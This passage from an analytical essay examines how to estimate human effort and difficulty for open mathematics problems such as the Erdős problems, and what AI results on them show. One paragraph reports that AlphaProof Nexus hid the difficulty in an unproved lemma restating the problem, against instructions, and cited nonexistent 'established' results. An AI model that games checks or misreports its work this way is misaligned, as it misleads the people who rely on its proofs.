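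The site added comments only in August 2025, so the threads cover almost none of the time that most of its problems have been open. Most discussions were also thin, with perhaps one comment that gave an example or said how hard the problem looked. Each page has fields where users can say that they are working on the problem or find it difficult, but few users seem to fill them in, so an empty field is weak evidence that nobody has tried. In December 2025, for example, both fields on Bloom's page for problem 143 were set to "None", although three mathematicians had published a partial solution that year.

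The largest workshop collection in *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) has 3,470 problems from meetings of the American Institute of Mathematics. A workshop list shows that a group of specialists heard a problem on a known date, which puts an upper limit on the work done there. If 30 people attended for 40 hours, they spent at most 1,200 person-hours on all the problems together. If five of them worked on one problem for two four-hour afternoons, that problem received 40 person-hours, but the list would look the same if nobody had worked on it.

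Such lists also rarely record what happened to the problems afterwards, so Yao and colleagues mark nearly all of the workshop problems as "unassessed". They know the year a problem was posed for only 28% of the 12,151 records in their whole collection.

### Prize money

Erdős attached prizes to hundreds of his problems. Thomas Bloom treats the amounts as a rough measure of how interested Erdős was in a problem, which is more cautious than reading them as a scale of difficulty. Bloom reports that Erdős first offered money for the unit distance problem in 1982, promising $300 for a proof or disproof of the conjectured bound, and that the published offer had risen to $500 by 1995.

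Most of this increase was inflation, rather than a sign that the problem became more valuable as people kept failing to solve it. US consumer prices rose by nearly 60% over those years, so $300 in 1982 was worth about $470 in 1995. The prize did not rise steadily either. In a paper about his geometry problems, Erdős (1986) offered $500 for a proof or disproof of sharper conjectures about distances, but only $250 for the bound that had been worth $300 four years earlier. He added that Endre Szemerédi, one of the three mathematicians behind the 4/3 exponent, thought this weaker bound might be within reach. The prize for it had dropped even though the total work done on it had certainly not decreased since 1982. Thomas Bloom's site, Erdős Problems, lists $500 next to the sharper version of the conjecture and mentions the $300 offer for the weaker one below it, so anyone comparing prizes also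 has to check which statement each prize was for.

Erdős chose his prize amounts quite casually. His friend Ronald Graham recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) that Erdős would present a nice problem he had thought about for a while but couldn't see how to solve, and suggest it might be worth $25 or possibly $100. A prize is therefore evidence that at least one very good mathematician had briefly tried the problem. Graham also says that Erdős thought one of his offers, $10,000 for a problem about gaps between prime numbers, was perhaps a bit "rash".

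Adamczewski and Bloom note that the amounts of Erdős's prizes could reflect importance, difficulty or both. He might therefore have offered $500 for an important question that he expected someone to answer within a few years, and the same amount for a curiosity that he thought almost hopeless. Mathematicians would probably spend far more time on the important question. Erdős usually set the prize before most of the work took place, so the amount was at best a forecast of the effort. A prize can also attract work. Szemerédi, who collected $1,000 in 1974, told Graham that he could certainly use the money.

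The absence of a prize is weak evidence of how much effort people have spent on a problem. When Thomas Bloom picked difficult and interesting problems for Epoch AI's benchmark, he included many that had no prize and left out some open problems with large prizes.

### The attempts nobody publishes

Most of these methods work better for problems where someone made progress. The American Mathematical Society says that articles in mathematics typically represent considerable advances. A mathematician who spends three months on a problem and gets nowhere usually has nothing to publish. Mehtaab Sawhney's time on problem 490 as a graduate student became public only because he later wrote about it in a paper by Bubeck and colleagues.

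Converting papers to hours makes this worse, because the figure of 500 hours per article comes from dividing all of a mathematician's research time, including time spent on failed projects, by the number of articles. The method therefore counts hours spent on failed projects toward the problems that led to papers, and assigns zero hours to any problem with no papers.

Thousands of hours of work on a problem could leave no published paper. Suppose that each serious attempt takes 100 hours and has a 5% chance of producing a partial result good enough to publish. After 20 attempts, or 2,000 hours, there is still a 36% chance that no paper exists. If the chance of a publishable result is only 1%, there is a 37% chance of no paper after 100 attempts, or 10,000 hours. So a problem with no papers may never have been attempted, or may be so hard that nobody has made publishable progress.

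The number of people who knew about a problem can often distinguish one that many people tried from one that few did. Alon heard Erdős mention the unit distance problem in lectures many times, and a standard book on open problems in the field describes it as possibly the best known, so thousands of people could have tried it. A question that appears once, near the end of a long paper, can only have been tried by people who read that far or heard about it from someone who had. Restatements in later papers, surveys and lectures do not show that anyone worked on the problem, but they can be used to put an upper limit on the number of attempts.

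### An estimate for two problems

The table below compares the unit distance problem with a hypothetical one that Erdős stated once in print, decades ago, and that nobody has published on. Every input is a guess made for this calculation. The range for the number of papers is loosely based on the length of Székely's reference list. The figure of 500 hours per author combines the society's publication rates with the guess of 1,000 research hours a year, and the lower figure of 250 allows for papers that are only partly about the problem.

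| Guess | Unit distance, low | Unit distance, high | Stated once, low | Stated once, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with some progress | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Authors per paper | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Hours per author per paper | 250 | 500 | – | – |
| People who tried and published nothing | 300 | 1,000 | 2 | 50 |
| Hours each of them spent | 10 | 200 | 2 | 20 |
| Hours Erdős spent before stating it | in papers | in papers | 1 | 20 |
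| **Total hours** | **13,000** | **300,000** | **5** | **1,020** |

For the unit distance problem, the low total is 13,000 hours, with 10,000 for the papers (20 × 2 × 250) and 3,000 for everyone else (300 × 10). The high total is 300,000 hours, with 100,000 for the papers and 200,000 for everyone else.

Starting from the low total and raising one input at a time to its high value shows which guess matters most. Raising the hours that each unpublished solver spent from 10 to 200 increases the total from 13,000 hours to 70,000. Raising the number of papers increases it to 53,000, and the other inputs matter less. For the problem stated once, the number of people who tried it matters most. Raising that number from 2 to 50 increases the total from 5 hours to 101, while raising the hours each person spent increases it only to 41. In both cases, the largest uncertainty is about people who published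 nothing, so a few interviews would narrow the range more than a more careful search for papers.

The ranges are very wide, but even the low estimate for the unit distance problem is about 13 times the high estimate for the other one. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 62,000 and 71 hours. If the first were ten times too high and the second ten times too low, the true values would be 6,200 and 710 hours, which still differ by a factor of nearly nine. Estimates accurate to within a factor of ten are enough to tell which of two problems received more effort if their midpoints differ by more than a factor of 100.

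The estimates are also good enough to change what a success would mean. Suppose a system's attempt is equivalent to 100 hours of human work and the largest plausible difficulty is a million hours. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, the system has between a 1.4% and a 25% chance of solving the obscure problem stated once, depending on where in the estimated range the true effort lies, and between a 0.03% and a 0.18% chance of solving the unit distance problem. Even at the low end of the first range and the high end of the second, it is about eight times as likely to solve the obscure problem.

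An estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten is too rough to rank problems whose effort differs by less than that. Much better evidence would be needed to tell whether a question with ten papers has received more work than one with three, and many of the problems on Thomas Bloom's site may be in this middle range.

The comparison is also less clear if we count only the hours spent looking for a counterexample. Thomas Bloom thinks most of the human effort on the unit distance problem probably went into trying to prove the conjecture. If 5% of the hours went into looking for a counterexample (another guess), that is between 650 and 15,000 hours, and the low end is below the high estimate for the obscure problem.

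### What to record

Future estimates would need less guesswork if people wrote down their failed attempts. Thomas Bloom, Tao and others already post failed literature searches on the site, and recording a failed proof attempt would take only a few more lines. The most useful details are how many people worked on the problem, how many hours they spent, what they knew and which answer they were trying to establish. An entry might read, "Three of us spent about 60 hours in total, 50 on a proof and 10 on a counterexample. Two of us work in combinatorics and one in analysis, and none of us knows much algebraic number theory."

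The number of people who worked on a problem and the hours they spent give the total effort. Recording each person's hours is also useful, because several people may each have stopped at the same obstacle.

The description of people's expertise should be specific enough for a later reader to notice which techniques nobody in the group knew, so "professional mathematicians" is too vague.

When people report their effort on a conjecture, the easiest detail to leave out is whether they were trying to prove or disprove it, since those who believe it may never consider that they are testing only one side. If they report the hours for each separately, someone who later sees an AI system disprove the conjecture can compare that result with the time people spent trying to disprove it.

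## How can difficulty be measured without relying on past effort?

Failed attempts set only a lower limit on a problem's difficulty, so even a complete record of the hours spent would not set an upper limit. Researchers can also use problems that someone can solve. They can time the people who solve them, compare which solvers succeed on which problems, or ask how much help an expert would need to find the solution.

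### Timing people at work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) gives the same software tasks to skilled people and to AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the system will succeed with a given reliability. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the system itself takes.

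METR first finds a human time for each task. It pays people to attempt the task, with a bonus for speed or success, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

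chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success), and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 12 hours and s = 1 would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

Some people fail because they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. METR leaves their attempts out of the mean, which probably makes hard tasks look easier than they are. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and two others work the full eight hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4 hours. In the constant-chance model, the best estimate of difficulty is the total hours worked divided by the number of successes, which is 30/3, or 10 hours. The right correction depends on why people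 failed, since someone who quit out of boredom after ten minutes provides little evidence that the task is hard.

Task times also depend on who is timed. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If those people took twice as long as typical specialists, every task time and every horizon would be doubled. The growth rate of the horizons would stay the same, because the error would double old and new figures alike. The objection therefore weakens METR's claim about what any one model can do more than it weakens the trend.

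Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, quoting METR's own list of differences from ordinary work: a program can score every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

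A time horizon could serve as the "100 hours of human work" in the earlier calculations, but only for tasks like METR's. In the constant-chance model, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours on such tasks would be equivalent to about 8 hours of human work (12 × ln 2). Nobody has shown that a horizon for software carries over to open problems in mathematics.

### When the tasks run out

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

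An example shows where such a wide interval comes from. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people four hours, and a model succeeds on 88% of the one-hour tasks and 73% of the four-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 16 hours. If the model succeeded on 78% of the four-hour tasks, the curve would cross at about 45 hours, and at 68% it would cross at about 9 hours. Luck on a few tasks could shift the success rate by five percentage points either way, and this moves the horizon by a factor of two or three because the crossing point lies well beyond the longest task in the suite.

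Choices in the analysis also matter more once this happens. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. In January, it had re-estimated 14 models on a new version of the suite.

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's figures that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks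 that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The last two accounts are second-hand, so their figures are less certain than METR's earlier ones.

Longer tasks are also expensive to time. Timing five specialists who each spend a month on one task would mean paying for five months of skilled work, and some of the specialists would fail. Estimates are cheaper, but they bring back some of the guesswork that timing was supposed to remove.

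The new suite also has tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers would not have predicted that result.

### The first team to finish

Security competitions provide data on how long people take to solve problems, without anyone having to pay for it. In a capture-the-flag competition, teams break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text, and the organisers record when each team submits it. The *first-solve time* is how long the fastest team took.

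*Cybench* (Zhang et al., 2024), a benchmark of 40 tasks from four competitions, measures difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. The hardest task took 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without extra guidance, the AI agents tested solved only tasks that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes. Those agents are now two years old, but the method is still useful.

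A first-solve time is the fastest team's time, so it depends on how many teams entered. In the constant-chance model, if one team would need 20 hours on average, the expected first-solve time is 2 hours with ten teams and 6 minutes with 200. If every team must complete the same long series of steps, adding teams makes much less difference. The clock also runs while teams are busy with other tasks. A task first solved in 11 minutes at a large competition may therefore be harder for a typical team than one first solved in an hour at a small competition.

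### Difficulty from a table of successes and failures

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, doesn't need a clock. It starts with a table that shows which solvers succeeded on which tasks, and it estimates the ability of every solver and the difficulty of every task together. In its simplest form, a solver with ability θ succeeds on a task with difficulty b with a probability of:

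1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower. METR's curve has the same form, but METR fixes difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time humans take. In item response theory, a computer instead searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table of results most likely.

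Suppose System X solves task A in 80% of its attempts and task B in 30%. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so we can set X's ability to 0. Task A then has a difficulty of −1.39 and task B a difficulty of 0.85. If System Y solves task A 95% of the time, its ability must be 1.56. The formula then predicts that Y will solve task B 67% of the time, although Y has never attempted it.

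The prediction relies on one ordering of tasks from easy to hard that holds for every solver, but people and AI systems may not share one. Suppose people solve task A 30% of the time and task B 80% of the time, the reverse of X's results. Difficulty fitted to X's results would put B 2.23 units above A, while difficulty fitted to people's results would put B 2.23 units below A. Combining the results with equal weight for both groups would give a 55% success rate on each task and make the tasks appear equally hard, which is wrong for both groups.

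Such reversals are likely, since training on a wide range of text gives an AI system an advantage on some problems, while people may do better on problems they can solve by drawing a picture. Difficulty estimates fitted only to AI results can show that one system did what others could not, but not that people would have found the task hard.

Item response theory also needs some successes to estimate a task's difficulty. If nobody has solved a task, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, however high the estimate already is. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other models solved none, so the results don't show which of the remaining 66 is hardest.

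### Problems solved but never published

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so a solution exists and AI systems can't have read it. The first ten questions came out in February 2026 as an informal experiment. Anyone could try them for a week, and the organisers didn't grade the answers or check how much people had helped the AI systems.

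*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers controlled much more tightly. Contributors supplied problems from their own research, with proofs of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, gave each 24 hours and allowed no human help. The systems produced 39 submissions rather than 40 because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers stopped one of them from answering problem 6. Thirty specialists refereed the submissions without knowing which system had written them, and each submission had two or three referees.

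A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 7 combines the results of all four systems. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed six. It was also the system that could not answer problem 6, but the organisers think it would plausibly have solved it, which is why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best score as six or seven.

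Contributors had also tested their problems on several AI models beforehand, with a 30-minute limit. None of those models solved any of the ten problems the organisers used, and the organisers dropped two other candidates whose answers followed quickly from published work. The set therefore leaves out problems that were easy for AI in April 2026, regardless of how hard people would have found them.

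Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof's problems as having "known difficulty". That is only partly true. The organisers asked each contributor to write a statement before the test with an estimate of difficulty, for example the time it took to solve the problem. A time for every problem would make it possible to draw a curve like METR's for research mathematics. Only five of the ten statements say how long the authors spent on the work behind the problem:

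| Problem | Time the authors reported | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of work time | 0 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 5, random differential equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months, for two people | 2 of 3 |

Assuming a 40-hour week, Larry Guth spent about 27 hours on problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it. Problem 6's two authors spent more than 600 hours between them, even if they worked on it only half the time, yet two systems produced essentially flawless proofs. The problem that took people less time was therefore harder for AI, which can happen when no single ranking of difficulty fits both people and AI systems. Five problems are far too few to establish a trend, and three of the four systems relied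 mainly on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, so their results aren't independent.

The reported times also measure different things. The time for problem 6 includes a summer its authors spent on a special case of a larger conjecture, while the AI systems received a precise statement and an instruction to prove it. Some of the reported months probably went into finding out what to prove. Problem 1 took its authors several days, but a referee remarked that an expert who knew certain papers well could have solved it in a few hours.

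The remaining statements show how much a time estimate depends on what the solver knows. Richard Schwartz based problem 2 on a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years. He had worked on the conjecture off and on for about four years. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. The statement for problem 10 estimates that a strong graduate student would need two or three weeks, but it doesn't report how long its authors took. The statement for problem 8 gives a 40–50% chance that a sufficiently advanced AI system would manage the hardest step. No submission passed on problem 8 or problem 10.

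First Proof may soon have the same trouble as METR. The third round, in October 2026, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) announced that each of the ten problems had been solved by at least one of the five systems, setting aside faults in citation and exposition. ProofCouncil solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven at a total cost of $36. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the rounds, because the problems and the scoring changed. In the third round, for example, a wrong answer could score below zero, so a system had a reason to submit nothing. Harder problems with recorded solving times would help, but the page limit restricts how hard they can be, and contributors can offer only problems they have solved.

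### Counting the hints an expert needs

A time estimate for Schwartz's problem falls from years to days if the solver has read one particular paper. Timothy Gowers, who runs a group in automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, proposes measuring difficulty by how much such information an expert lacks. In his section of the paper by Alon and colleagues, he calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Gowers replaces the program with a sequence of hints, and the computer with an expert who uses the hints to reconstruct the proof.

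Gowers measures hints in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. The length of the hints can't be the whole score, because an expert without a k-bit hint could try all 2^k possible hints in turn. He therefore suggests a score of roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs to finish the proof with the hint.

Longer hints reduce t but increase 2^k. A hint that spelled out the entire proof would leave nothing to do, but it would be thousands of bits long. The sensible score for a problem is the lowest one that any hint achieves. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that trying one possible hint takes an hour:

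| Hint length (k) | Possible hints (2^k) | Hours to finish (t) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 400 | 432 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 20 | 1,044 |

The five-bit hint would give the problem a difficulty of 432. Gowers acknowledges that the formula leaves out time spent exploring wrong hints. If each possible hint took ten hours to try, the five-bit score would rise to 720.

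Gowers then applies the idea to the counterexample that an OpenAI model found to the unit distance conjecture. To measure the hints, he imagines a book in which the hints that are useful most often have the shortest codes. His first hint is "look for a counterexample", which the book could encode as the single bit 0, with 1 for "look for a proof".

Counting the hint as one bit understates how much it would have helped. Gowers thinks it should count for more because he had considered it unlikely that the conjecture was false, and he believes most others had too. In information theory, the standard value of a hint that an expert gives a probability of p is log2(1/p) bits. For an expert who put the chance of a counterexample at 1 in 16, the first hint would be worth four bits. The same correction would apply to a short proof that depends on an idea from a distant field that seems to have "no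 right to work".

The second hint, also a general-purpose move, leads the expert to generalise the best existing construction, Erdős's square grid. If we treat each grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, the grid becomes a number system called the Gaussian integers. A distance of √m occurs often in the grid when m is a sum of two squares in many ways, as 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √m turns all those distances into unit distances. Gowers thinks that once an expert sees the grid as a number system, it is natural to try similar ones.

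Gowers lacks the background in algebraic number theory to judge the next step, so he asked his co-author Will Sawin for the third hint. Sawin suggested using a sequence of larger and larger number fields while keeping the size of certain prime ideals (the counterpart of prime numbers in those fields) within a fixed limit. He thought this would lead to substantial progress but probably wouldn't reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise, so the three hints are not a complete set.

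Even so, Gowers's impression is that the full sequence would be fairly short, even with the surprise included, because many of the ideas were already in the literature. An expert either knows such an idea or needs only a general hint to look it up. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which settled Erdős's related conjecture on distinct distances, would need a considerably longer sequence because it combined several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He calls this comparison "speculating wildly".

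Gowers gives no bit counts, and the formula is very sensitive to them. If the three hints were worth 4, 3 and 6 bits, the total would be 13 bits, which gives 8,192 possible sequences. If the total were really 16 bits, there would be 65,536, so an error of one bit per hint changes the score by a factor of eight. A proof that needed 26 bits would have about 67 million possible sequences. The measure may separate two proofs as different as he believes these are, but it could not rank proofs of similar difficulty.

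His guess also bears on what the result shows about AI. If the sequence was short, the model may have succeeded because it knows a great deal of mathematics and has the capacity to pursue statements that look unlikely to be true, which both help it find proofs with low complexity. Gowers doesn't expect this limit to reassure mathematicians for long. He bets that AI will soon solve many problems that they will find hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

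### Comparing the measures

Most of these measures are available only for problems that someone has solved, and they differ in how much the solution can colour the result:

| Measure | Needs a known solution? | Can be fixed before an AI attempt? | Risk of hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed human work | No, but some people must succeed | Yes | Low |
| First-solve time | Yes, the organisers hide the answer | Yes | Low |
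| Item response theory | No, but some solvers must succeed | Yes, from earlier solvers' results | Low |
| Authors' own solving time | Yes | Yes, in a statement written beforehand | Moderate |
| Length of hints | Yes | Only if someone already has a proof | High |

Timing people as they work is least prone to hindsight bias because they don't yet know the answer. But authors who report their own solving time usually rely on memory, as Guth did for work he had done as a postdoctoral researcher. Hints are most prone to hindsight bias because whoever writes them knows which path leads to the proof and can easily forget the many promising moves that would have failed.

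None of these methods can determine how difficult a problem is while it is still open. The best substitute is a specialist's guess of how long a solution would take, which some benchmarks of open problems collect. These methods are more useful for measuring a system's ability on solved problems with recorded times, before anyone interprets its success on an open one.

After an AI system solves an open problem, researchers could also reduce hindsight bias by testing specialists who have not seen the proof, before it becomes public. They could give these specialists the hints one at a time, and record how long each person worked and which hint was enough. Some of the specialists should receive plausible hints that lead nowhere, to measure how long people take to abandon wrong hints, which Gowers's formula leaves out.

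## What happened when AI was run over long lists of little-studied problems?

Between late 2025 and autumn 2026, several groups ran AI systems over long lists of open problems and published how many they had attempted, a number that announcements of single successes usually leave out. Most of the problems had received little attention, so the results show how AI performs on problems that people have made little effort to solve.

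### Finding solutions that already existed

AI first made a large difference to the Erdős list by searching old papers. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the problems. Bubeck and colleagues also report that existing papers contained notable partial results on ten other problems, and that Sawhney and Sellke corrected a misprint in the statement of problem 1041.

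GPT-5 could recognise answers that a keyword search would probably miss, such as Pommerenke's side comment on problem 1043, but none of this is evidence that it could prove anything new.

Other lists have similar gaps. Yao and colleagues dropped a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of questions in group theory, after a second review found its answer already in the literature.

### 700 problems in a week

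The announcement about GPT-5 drew many more people to the Erdős problems. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, including the failures.

Aletheia's built-in verifier, which checks answers in ordinary language, marked 212 of the 700 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27. Specialists then examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new.

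The graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of the 212 answers. They found 137 of them (68.5%) fundamentally flawed, even though all had passed Aletheia's own check. Another 50 were mathematically correct but did not answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Some of these problems had faulty statements, and in other cases Aletheia misread a technical term because nobody had given it the conventions used on Bloom's site. Only 13 answers (6.5%) correctly addressed the intended question.

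Nine of the 13 were not new. For five problems, Aletheia pointed to a solution in the literature. For the other four, it produced its own solution, and people later found an earlier one. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors knowing that they had settled a question by Erdős. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

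That leaves four new solutions, two of which settle only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues think that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises, given what was already published. The solution to problem 652, for example, follows immediately from known results.

Feng and colleagues make a partial exception for problem 1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. It asks whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational if the whole numbers in it grow fast enough. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer. Four accepted it, but one rejected it because a key step relied on unnamed "standard comparison theorems", and discussion didn't settle the disagreement. Feng and colleagues therefore used an answer from another run. Mathematicians later generalised the result with AI help, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes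 an AI system that turned the theorems in the resulting paper into formal proofs.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". Their count of new solutions supports this, since it fell from nine to four as they and others found earlier solutions. They think it plausible that people had also solved the remaining four problems years ago but never published the results because they seemed too minor. Nobody can check whether this happened. The conclusion also covers only the problems that Aletheia resolved, and the other 687 may be obscure, difficult or both.

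### Why 13 out of 700 is not a proof success rate

Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, which looks like the share of open problems that Aletheia can solve. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Total | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete new solutions | 2 | 0.3% |
| Also new solutions to part of a problem | 4 | 0.6% |
| Also Aletheia's own solutions that turned out not to be new | 8 | 1.1% |
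| Also solutions located in the literature | 13 | 1.9% |
| Also correct answers to an unintended question | 63 | 9.0% |

The fairest measure of Aletheia's ability to prove things is probably 8, because an earlier proof it didn't know about would not have made its own proof easier to find. This assumes that Aletheia did not learn the proofs in training. Feng and colleagues checked its reasoning logs and saw no sign that it had copied them, but they can't rule out what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a system reproduces training data without attribution. The number of results that count as new mathematics is at most 4.

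The 700 problems are also a poor denominator for a success rate. Nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier did not pass, so some may be correct. The list also included problems with published solutions, for which a new result was impossible, and problems whose faulty statements made them trivial. Another 12 answers received no clear verdict, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

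### The story of problem 728

A month after the Aletheia run, problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully solved by AI without human guidance. Sothanaphan recorded what happened almost day by day.

The problem, from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus, concerns when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Without further conditions it is trivial, because if a = n, both expressions equal n! × b!. The division then always works, and the excess of a + b over n is b, which can be arbitrarily large. In the repaired version, a and b must be smaller than n by at least a fixed percentage of n, and the question is whether the excess can still be as large as a multiple of log n.

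On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem's statement on the site was still vague, however, and the forum's users decided that the proof settled only one reading of it. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument extended to the version they now thought Erdős had intended. It answered that it did, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January. Some people thought the second proof relied on a human's observation, but Barreto said he had not supplied one, and Tao also vouched for the AI systems' autonomy.

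The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the excess is k. The question then becomes whether the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m", which can be checked one prime at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 is written 12 in base 3, and adding it to itself produces two carries, so "10 choose 5", which is 252, is divisible by 3 exactly twice. Large digits force carries, and by a counting argument, if M is large, some m between M and 2M has enough large digits in every relevant base.

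A forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving, searched the literature and found none for problem 728. But the AI proof's method was close to earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, who had studied the divisors of the same binomial coefficient in 2015. When forum users asked Pomerance about the proof, he replied on 11 January that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his 2015 argument. He then wrote up the modified argument, which gave a slightly stronger result than the first AI proof.

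Pomerance already knew that the statement was true, which makes a proof easier to find. Even so, his quick reply suggests that problem 728 was not very difficult for the person who knew the method best.

AI systems also solved problem 729 on 10 January and problem 401 on 11 January. People then noticed that small changes to the argument for problem 728 would solve both, so the three solved problems represent roughly one idea.

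Feng and colleagues also counted the new solutions that AI systems had found autonomously, including those obtained by other people. The 5 February 2026 version of their paper lists eight complete solutions and two partial ones. Barreto, a co-author, says that the arguments for four of the eight, problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, closely follow earlier human work. For a fifth, problem 281, someone had since found an older solution that used a different argument.

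### 353 statements in Lean

Grading informal proofs takes time, and even experts disagree about them. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this work by accepting only proofs in Lean. Their Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs with gaps. A specialised prover called AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps, while another model ranks the unfinished proofs so the search can continue from the most promising ones.

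They ran the system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, and stopped each search after 3,000 rounds if it had found no proof. It resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. The nine come from seven numbered problems, because two problems contributed two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the listed question, and Erdős did not pose one of them.

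This figure is closer to a proof success rate than 13 out of 700 is, because Lean checked every proof that counted and the researchers attempted every available statement. But a correct argument that the system could not express in Lean counts as a failure. The statements can also be wrong. Two of them used a different notion of density from the one intended, and the system proved them as written. After the researchers corrected the statements, it solved those too.

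AlphaProof Nexus's failures help to explain why so many of Aletheia's answers were wrong. AlphaProof Nexus often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when the researchers told it not to. It also relied on "established" results that did not exist. Lean rejects both kinds of gap, but a hurried reader might miss them in an ordinary written proof.

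At least one of the solved problems was not neglected. Problem 12, from 1970, concerns infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. Such a set cannot contain 3, 4 and 5 together, for example, because 3 divides 4 + 5. The question is how dense such a set can be. Tsoukalas and colleagues cite three earlier papers on it, with four authors in total. At 250 to 500 hours per author, the rule of thumb used earlier, the papers represent 1,000 to 2,000 hours of work, well below the estimate for the unit distance problem.

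Each success cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting the failed searches. If all 353 searches had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement resolved. The true figure may be higher, since the failed searches ran to the limit.

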